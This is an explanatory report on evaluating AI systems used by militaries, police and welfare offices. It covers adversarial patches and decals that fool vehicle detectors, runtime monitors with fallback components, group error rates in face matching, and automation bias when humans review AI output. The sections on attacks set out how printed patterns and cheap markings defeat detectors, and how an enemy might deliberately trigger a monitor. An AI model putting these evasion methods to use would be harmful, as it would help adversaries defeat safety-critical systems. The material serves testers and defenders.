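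In pictures with the patterns added by computer, strips on three sides of the car worked best and reduced the detector's average score for the presence of an object by 85.5 per cent. With printed patterns, the roof sheet worked best and reduced the score to between about 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof sheet's more consistent visibility. A tester who had used the computer results to choose which pattern to print would have chosen the less effective one.

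Shrestha and colleagues got much weaker results against detectors. They limited their decals to colours their printer could reproduce, and compared each with a decal of the same size that had no attack pattern. In simulated pictures, the attack decals defeated four detectors in 2.9 to 6.8 per cent of cases, while the plain ones did so in 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. So between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came merely from putting an object of that size on the vehicle.

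They also printed a decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures that matched the simulated altitudes. If its true success rate were 13.3 per cent, it would fail all 21 times in 5 per cent of such tests, so the test cannot rule out success rates below 13.3 per cent. The simulated success rate for pictures taken from nearly overhead was 12.1 per cent. The physical test is therefore compatible both with no effect and with everything the simulation predicted. It also cannot show how the decal would perform on full-size vehicles outdoors.

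### Are laboratory attacks too unrealistic to matter?

This research offers plenty of support to people who doubt that such attacks would work in the field. An enemy will rarely have full knowledge of the model, a clean print and an aircraft overhead in the right position. DARPA acknowledges that researchers have usually tested attacks under "relatively pristine control" and have not practically demonstrated them in operational settings. Printed patterns also become less effective with distance, because a camera high above cannot pick up fine detail. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a decal's success rate against one image model fell from 69.1 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 metres, and many military aircraft fly far higher than that.

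DARPA concludes from the lack of operational evidence that the risks are largely unknown, not that they are small. Unlike a laboratory, an enemy can try dozens of cheap ideas, watch which vehicles get hit, and repeat whatever seems to work.

Researchers and buyers should also use the comparison with plain decals differently. A researcher testing whether a clever pattern works should subtract the effect of a plain one, but a buyer should look at the total effect, because a launcher that the system misses is just as dangerous if a plain board hid it. An attacker needs no expertise in machine learning to paint an ordinary cargo marking on a truck, yet Shrestha and colleagues found that such a marking defeated one model, which finds objects from a written description, in about a third of cases.

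Testers should therefore start with cheap materials such as nets, tarpaulins, boards and paint, and try them on real vehicles at the altitudes where the system will fly. If a system does poorly on computer-altered pictures, testers should run a physical test before deciding whether to reject it. The physical test also needs enough pictures to show whether an attack works. Shrestha and colleagues estimate they would have needed around 100 pairs of pictures to distinguish their simulated success rate from zero.

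### When a simpler component takes over

Engineers can also limit the damage when a model fails. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it runs and switches to a simpler, more dependable component when it detects a problem. The monitor might check whether an input is unlike the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the model's answer. The fallback for the launcher finder might be an older program that looks for long cylinders on wheels.

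In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense tells testers to examine the monitor, the fallback, the switch between them and how the whole combination behaves. Good results for the model and the monitor are not enough. Suppose the system examines pictures of 1,000 launchers, 900 in clear air and 100 in fog. The model finds 90 per cent of the launchers in clear air and 40 per cent of those in fog. The monitor sends the fallback 80 of the foggy pictures and, by mistake, 50 of the clear ones. The fallback finds 70 per cent of launchers in clear air.

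| | Found in clear air | Found in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| With a fallback that finds 70% in fog | 800 | 64 | 864 |
| With a fallback that finds 45% in fog | 800 | 44 | 844 |

With the weaker fallback, the combination finds fewer launchers than the model alone. Testers who tried the fallback only in clear air would not know whether they had the weaker one. They need to test it on the pictures the monitor sends to it, which will usually be the hardest ones. They should also check whether an enemy can trigger the monitor deliberately, since an enemy who cannot fool the model may settle for forcing the air force to use the older program.

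Switching time is critical when the software controls a vehicle. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second, and the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect a problem and the switch takes another 0.2, the drone travels 10 metres before the fallback takes over. The monitor must therefore start detecting the problem more than 10 metres before the last point where the fallback could avoid a collision. Testers also have to check the return to the main model, because a system that switches back and forth several times a second may perform worse than either component alone.

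The safety limit is hard to define when it depends on speed, height, wind and many other factors. In its autonomous systems guidebook, the Department of Defense calls defining this limit and checking it in real time a significant challenge. It also recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause faults, such as a lost network connection or a full memory, to see whether the system recovers. Engineers can keep the monitor, the switch and the fallback small, which makes proofs more practical for these parts than for the main model.

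If the fallback is a person, testers also have to measure attention, fatigue and response time. The guidebook describes how experts reviewed the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller after the mandatory safety checks but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some procedures for passing control between the software and a human were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was possibly unsafe.

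## Should error rates be measured separately for different groups of people?

An overall error rate is an average, so it can be low even when a system often fails for a small group. Suppose face-matching software wrongly flags 1 per cent of 9,000 people in one group and 10 per cent of 1,000 people in another. That makes 90 + 100 = 190 errors among 10,000 people, an overall rate of 1.9 per cent. An official who sees only the overall rate will not know that the second group's error rate is ten times the first's.

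Separate error rates matter most when a government uses software to identify, investigate or pay people. A mistake may lead to an arrest or a month without income, and people cannot choose another police force or welfare office. By contrast, someone whose phone fails to recognise their face can type a password instead.

### The test of British police software

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. They make around 25,000 such searches a month in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold as possible matches.

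Police had been searching faces in the database for ten years when the Home Office commissioned an independent test of this software, made by Cognitec, in winter 2023. The results appeared in December 2025 in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets), including selfies and pictures from phones and ordinary cameras. It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

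The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, so these results alone would have shown almost no difference between groups. But with no threshold, the software returns somebody for every search, even when the person is not in the collection. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed, so that any match was wrong.

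| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all searches | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 15.8% | 20.9% |
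| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 48.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate was 2.7 per cent, but the rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent. Breaking the results down by ethnicity alone would not have shown how high the rate was for Black women, because the rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5 per cent.

Testers should publish the error rate for each group, because the size of the disparity depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for White women, and the gap is about 10 percentage points. At 0.70, the rate is less than five times as high, but the gap is 57 points. Comparing only the ratios would make the lower threshold look fairer, although it produces a wrong match in most searches for Black women. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the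 White women's rate is close to zero.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the wrong matches, but the software then finds volunteers at different rates: 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of White volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers.

A wrong match usually harms someone other than the person in the picture, because it can turn somebody with an old custody photograph into a suspect. That person will usually belong to the same group as the person police are looking for, so each group's share of wrong matches also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would then make up 9 per cent of the wrong top matches, though they account for about 1 per cent of the arrests in its figures. White men would make up 29 per cent, compared with 69 per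 cent of arrests. These shares are only illustrative, because the real database has a different mix of people from the test collection.

The laboratory calls a system equitable if groups do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if the differences have no practical effect on the people concerned. The second condition is weak because a test with too few volunteers will rarely find a significant difference. At 0.85, for example, the rates were too low for the laboratory to establish any difference between groups, although Black women still had the highest rate. A buyer would do better to ask how large the gap could be, given the size of the test.

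### What the police did with the threshold

UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold the next month.

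In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said it did so to protect the public from people who could cause harm. That is a serious reason, since a missed match may leave a violent offender free. To judge whether the reason was good enough, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. The police probably lost more, because real pictures from security cameras are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, but a count of possible matches cannot show how many correct ones were lost.

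The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the Home Office said that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software does that only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise on these photographs. At that setting, the software finds 97.4 per cent of the people in the collection, and no group has a wrong-match rate above 1.2 per cent.

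Both bodies rely on people to catch the mistakes. A trained operator and an investigating officer must look at each possible match and seek other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But CaraComp, which sells facial recognition software, reports in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that inspectors later found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches and that police did not always record their searches. Without those records, nobody can work out error rates by group for searches in real cases.

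The bias also went unreported to the people meant to oversee the police. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, complained that it had heard about the problem only the week before. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO called for every force to test routinely for discriminatory results.

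### Do newer algorithms have the same problem?

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released the version that police used in 2020 and has updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says police can use it at certain threshold settings with no statistically significant bias, but a force could choose other settings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of Parliament, asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police had to keep to the unbiased settings. In November 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police use of such software and for an independent body with power to enforce standards, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*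 (2026).

At NIST, the American standards agency, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. They found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Overall accuracy has improved a great deal since then, but large ratios remain. According to a Federation of American Scientists finding cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false-positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

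That comparison is probably between one of the groups with the highest error rates and one with the lowest, so most differences between groups will be smaller. It also leaves out the actual error rates. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher one would be about one in 2,800, which may be acceptable for unlocking a phone but not for searching 19 million photographs. Still, the result shows that a buyer cannot infer from a system's high overall ranking that it performs equally well across groups.

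### Why fairness measures conflict

A better algorithm can reduce errors for every group at once, but there is a mathematical limit to how equal an imperfect system can be when groups differ in their base rates. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag claims for investigation. The office receives 3,000 claims from each of two groups, and 20 per cent of group A's claims contain a serious error, compared with 10 per cent of group B's. The model has the same recall (70 per cent) and precision (60 per cent) for both groups.

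| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a serious error | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 420 | 210 |
| Correct claims flagged | 280 | 140 |
| All claims flagged | 700 (23.3%) | 350 (11.7%) |
| False-positive rate | 280 / 2,400 = 11.7% | 140 / 2,700 = 5.2% |

An honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. Yet a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds the same share of errors. The general relationship, with *p* as the base rate, is:

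false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If a model has the same precision and recall for two groups, but *p*, the proportion of actual positives, differs between them, then its false-positive rates must also differ, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. Chouldechova (2017) derived this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of scores that American courts use to predict reoffending.

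The office can equalise the false-positive rates only by letting recall or precision differ between the groups. It could lower group A's rate to 5.2 per cent by flagging fewer of its claims. If precision stayed at 60 per cent, recall for group A would fall from 70 to 31 per cent. If recall somehow stayed at 70 per cent, precision for group A would have to rise to 77 per cent, and a flag would then be more likely to be correct in group A than in the other group.

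Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, so that the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Suppose also that claims with errors have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and that correct claims have the same average score, *x*. Then for each group:

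*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, and therefore *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*

Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless the model is perfect, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Officials should decide which measure matters most based on what the system does to people. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, the false-positive rate is probably the most important, because it is the chance that someone who has done nothing wrong will be flagged. If a flag brings help, as when a hospital calls a patient at risk of suicide, recall matters more. Precision matters to anyone who must decide how much to trust a flag. Testers should report all three for each group and ask officials to choose the most important one before seeing the results, since afterwards they could easily pick whichever measure the system passes.

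The base rates may be wrong. A welfare office knows about errors only in the claims it has investigated. If its staff have been more suspicious of group A for years and have checked its claims more closely, they will have found more errors there, and part of the apparent difference between the groups will come from that extra scrutiny.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before deploying Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that analysed the age-estimation software, published an account of the project in June 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

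The city did not give the model applicants' nationality, sex or age, but in the city's tests, the first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Leaving out a characteristic does not prevent this, because other information, such as a person's past addresses or benefits, can be correlated with it. The city was most concerned about people being investigated without cause, so it compared wrongful flags across groups.

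It then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 400 investigations of migrants, of which 200 found a problem (50 per cent), and 600 of other people, of which 180 did (30 per cent). The rate over all 1,000 cases is 38 per cent. Developers can give each migrant case a weight of 0.76 if it found a problem and 1.24 if it did not. For the other group, the weights are about 1.27 and 0.89. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 38 per cent, so the model is less likely to associate signs of being a migrant with a problem.

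Reweighting reduced the bias against migrants in the city's tests. When the city then piloted Smart Check on new applications, the bias reversed, and the system wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. With little benefit to offset the unfairness, the city ended the project.

Reweighting could still be useful despite the reversal, since a pilot contains few wrongful flags in any one group, and new applicants may differ from the people whom caseworkers chose to investigate in the past. But reweighting corrects a model for the old data, so testers have to measure the groups again on new cases. Amsterdam did this and then stopped using its model. The British police kept using their software even after learning, years into its use, that it was biased.

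### Groups in military testing

For a military system, the most useful groups may be types of vehicle or building instead of categories such as race. The launcher finder raised 198 false alarms among 9,900 other vehicles, a rate of 2 per cent. They might have fallen like this:

| Vehicle | Number | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and buses | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Cranes and farm vehicles | 600 | 45 | 7.5% |
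| Fuel trucks | 300 | 108 | 36% |

The driver of a fuel truck is in far more danger than the overall rate suggests. The figures also show that the system would do worse in a region with more fuel trucks. If 1,200 of the 9,900 vehicles were fuel trucks, with correspondingly fewer cars and buses, it would raise about 518 false alarms instead of 198.

For a system that looks for armed people, testers would need to compare error rates across regions, styles of dress and the things civilians carry. A model may mistake a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle, particularly if its training pictures showed few farmers. Research on civilian software suggests that such regional differences exist. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial image-recognition services on photographs of household objects from many countries. The services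 did worse on objects from poorer households, partly because things such as soap look different in those homes.

Armies publish little about measuring error rates separately for different groups, and the Department of Defense manual does not specify which groups to compare. Testers could start with civilian objects that people mistake for the target, then add those that the system mistakes for it in early trials. They can stage scenes with trucks and volunteers in local dress. Real pictures from a war are harder to label, because a photograph often cannot show whether a man in ordinary clothes is a civilian.

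### Objections to testing by group

Splitting the laboratory's 401 volunteers by three ethnicities, two sexes and four age bands would make 24 groups of about 17 people, and some would look worse than others by luck alone. The main comparisons are still worth making, but this is a good reason to choose them in advance. The laboratory had only 60 Black women, so its 95 per cent interval for their wrong-match rate at 0.80 is wide, from about 5 to 15 per cent, but even the lower end is well above the overall rate.

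Agencies also often lack the data to measure error rates by group. A welfare office may not record ethnicity, and people may reasonably object if it starts to do so. The laboratory avoided this problem by using volunteers who described their own ethnicity and consented to the use of their photographs. Volunteers can't replace welfare claims in the same way, because testers need real cases with known outcomes. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A separate test team could hold the data so that caseworkers never see it.

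Officials have a practical reason to measure error rates separately for each group. Even an official who wants only to catch criminals needs to know whether searches for one group return far more wrong matches, because officers will spend time on those leads while the real suspect is elsewhere. Some critics consider such tests political, and they have a point about the choice of what to equalise, since Chouldechova's formula doesn't settle whether an honest claimant's risk of investigation matters more than finding the same share of errors in each group.

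A more controversial remedy would be to set different thresholds for different groups, such as 0.85 when police search for Black women and 0.80 for everyone else. On the laboratory's figures, wrong matches for Black women would fall from 9.9 to 1.2 per cent of searches, and the software would still find 98 per cent of those in the collection. But officers would have to classify each person by race and sex from a blurred picture, and treating people differently on that basis may be unlawful. Using 0.85 for everyone would avoid both problems and, on the test photographs, lower recall by 1.6 percentage points.

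## How should the people who use the system be tested with it?

Officials often answer worries about a system's mistakes by saying that a person checks its output. British police say this about face matches. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the Iran campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This helps only if the person catches enough of the system's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers, and testers can measure how often each happens.

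### How a reviewer can make results worse

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 900 right. A reviewer then checks each answer and mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 (90.0%) |
| Catches 30% of errors | 30 | 45 | 885 (88.5%) |
| Catches 60% of errors | 60 | 45 | 915 (91.5%) |

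If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *o* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns, then:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*. Here, that means catching more than 45 per cent of the errors.

As a model becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to improve on its answers. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time and the reviewer overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers, the two together will be right about 95 per cent of the time, even if the reviewer corrects every error. A reviewer who improved accuracy before a model update may therefore reduce it afterwards.

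The reviewer of a weak model has to catch most of its errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven, the US military's main AI targeting program, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. A reviewer who overturned 5 per cent of that model's correct answers would have to catch about 68 per cent of its errors just for the team to match analysts working alone. Maven has probably improved since then.

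A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if some errors are much worse than others. In the second row of the table, the reviewer prevents 30 mistakes and causes 45. If the 30 mistakes would have been strikes on fuel trucks, and the 45 each let a launcher escape for a day, many commanders would accept the trade.

The results also depend on which outputs the reviewer sees. The launcher finder marked 90 of 100 launchers and raised 198 false alarms. If an analyst checks only the marked vehicles, rejects 80 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the launchers, 81 launchers and about 40 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 31 to 67 per cent, but recall falls from 90 to 81 per cent. The analyst cannot recover the ten launchers that the system missed, because they are among the unmarked vehicles.

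### Measuring the manual's criteria

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 gives eight criteria for "human-machine integration", but few ways to measure them. For the launcher finder, testers could use these:

| Criterion | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| What the system and its user are meant to do | Share of complete jobs, from picture to report, that analysts finish as planned |
| Usability | Time and mistakes in common actions, such as rejecting a detection |
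| Accuracy, response time and workload | Correct reports per hour as the number of pictures rises |
| Whether users can predict and interpret its actions | How often analysts correctly guess, before seeing the answer, whether the system will be right |
| Confidence between user and system | Override rates on right and on wrong answers |
| Recognising and reacting to unexpected behaviour | Share of planted errors caught; time to notice and to stop the system |
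| Instructions and resources | Results of new users who have had only the standard training |
| Effectiveness of the team | Team results compared with the model alone and with people alone |

Two of these criteria need more than the manual provides. It describes workload as how much work the system can handle, which leaves out how much the analyst can. Testers should keep raising the number of pictures per hour until analysts start missing errors they caught at a slower pace. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could help show when someone is overloaded.

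Under the manual, testers should also evaluate "the existence of confidence" between user and system. But an analyst is worse off trusting a wrong answer than doubting it. A better target is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability in each situation justifies. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, analysts should override it far more often in fog.

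*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. The distinction is useful, but the paper takes its definition of trustworthiness from information security, which covers keeping information confidential, intact and available. A system could meet that definition and still mark fuel trucks as launchers. Testers need to measure the system's error rate in each condition before they can say whether analysts trust it too much.

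Testers can plant errors among real outputs to measure how many the analysts catch. They should keep the error rate realistic, because people look harder when every fifth answer is wrong. A realistic rate makes tests long. If one answer in 100 is wrong and each takes 30 seconds to check, analysts need about 42 hours to see 50 errors. Ten analysts could share that, at about four hours each, and testers could compare the first hour with the last. Testers should also run some sessions at night and include long stretches without errors, since boredom may do as much damage as fatigue. According to the human-factors research that Richard and colleagues review, operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, and are then less ready to step in when it fails.

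Airport security already does something similar in daily work. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags and records whether screeners notice them. An army that did this with targets would need a reliable way to remove each fake target before anyone could act on it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system is an older example of people relying on a classifier that was sometimes wrong. Its software used rules instead of machine learning to sort radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

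In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, partly because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The plane's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

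Some of the faults were known before the war. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, later wrote that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem too, but that the army had neither fixed it properly nor covered it in crews' training.

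The task force also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With some 60 Patriot units monitoring the sky, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a missile, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous.

Testing the software and the identification equipment separately could not show whether a crew would catch a mistake. To find out, testers would have had to give isolated crews a false missile track and a minute to decide, and count how many held their fire. They would also have needed to include tracks of real missiles, because a crew that never fires would pass the first test.

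### Experiments on too much and too little reliance

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. This makes sense, because someone who is worse than the model at recognising launchers will often be wrong about when to overrule it.

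Over-reliance can be severe even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists also fell, from 82 to 46 per cent.

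Teaching people about AI may not be enough to stop them from relying on its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a test of 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor was given six cases, and half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

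Other experiments have found the opposite problem, in which people gain little from a system that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have ignored good advice, and others may not have known how to get it from the model.

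Showing users the reasons for an answer does not reliably solve either problem. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations made over-reliance worse, particularly when they only made an answer sound more plausible. Testers should therefore compare how many planted errors analysts catch with and without the explanations.

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and military staff planned responses to simulated battle problems. In one round, the air force judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans to be viable. People working without the software took about 19 minutes on average, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. After an earlier round, Major General Robert Claude said that software produced plans in about ten seconds but that not all of them were workable. These results are good evidence that software can plan quickly.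 To judge how well officers and software work together, the air force would also need to know how often officers choose an unworkable plan.

Armies and welfare offices can't use these results to estimate how often their own staff would catch wrong advice. The doctors were reading prepared cases away from any fighting, and the share of wrong advice was far higher than a buyer would accept in a real system. Analysts in a war might be more careful because lives depend on them, or less careful because they are short of sleep. A welfare caseworker may have to justify in writing only the decisions that override the system, which would encourage approvals in a way that a laboratory experiment does not. Buyers should therefore test the system with their own users, rules and deadlines.

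### Human judgement as a test target

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no measure of what is appropriate. A tester could easily reduce the requirement to checking that the screen has an "approve" button.

A more demanding test is whether people's decisions change when the facts do. Testers could write 40 pairs of cases in which the system recommends a strike. The two cases in each pair would be identical except that one contained a fact that ought to stop the strike, such as a playground beside the building. The testers would then count how often officers approved the ordinary case and rejected the other, giving different officers different amounts of time. The results might look like this:

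| Time for each case | Pairs decided correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| 3 minutes | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 1 minute | 14 of 40 (35%) |

If the pass mark were 85 per cent, officers would need more than three minutes per case, and ten minutes would be enough. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or 21 officers each working eight hours without a break. Five officers working the same hours would have only 2.4 minutes per target, which is too little time to meet the pass mark.

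Officers also need the authority to say no, so some test cases should put them under pressure, for example by having a senior officer ask why the strike is late. If rejections become much rarer under this pressure, better software or more time alone is unlikely to restore the officers' judgement.

### Review time in the Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran has made review time a public issue. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials suggested that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up.

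The published figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Kane and Chaudhry's figure of roughly 1,000 is for targets that AI generated and ranked in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, says the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in that time. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said the system "suggested hundreds of targets".

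The difference matters because the military may have reviewed a target months before striking it. In *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, CSIS refers to an "original list" of targets and says the military probably added targets more slowly after using up that list. This suggests at least some of the first day's targets were ready in advance.

If reviewers had checked every target on the day of the strike, the time they had for each would have depended on how many of them were working. The table also includes a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from a recent book on Maven.

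| Reviewers at work at any moment | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 58 minutes |

In an earlier series of exercises, a US Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to CSIS. If 20 people worked in three shifts and only reviewed targets, they would have less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day. Nobody has published the number of reviewers in the Iran campaign. According to *War games*, a Bloomberg story carried by Jewish World Review, a Central Command spokesman said only that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification".

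A strike on the first day of the war hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the findings. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed, but their observations were not in the main targeting database. Officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

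Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* disagree about the last point. Semafor notes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab was a fixed site the military already knew about. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, commanders can order an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so before these strikes.

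On either account, the record was out of date, and more time would not have helped a reviewer who had only that record. Testers should therefore plant errors in the data as well as in the model's answers. They could give one group of reviewers an outdated entry for a building and another group the same entry with a recent satellite picture. If the first group catches 5 per cent of such errors and the second catches 80 per cent, the buyer knows that the system should show reviewers recent pictures alongside the records.

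Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An AI check could be very useful if it draws on recent images or public business listings, which included the school, but it will repeat the same mistake if it uses the same database.

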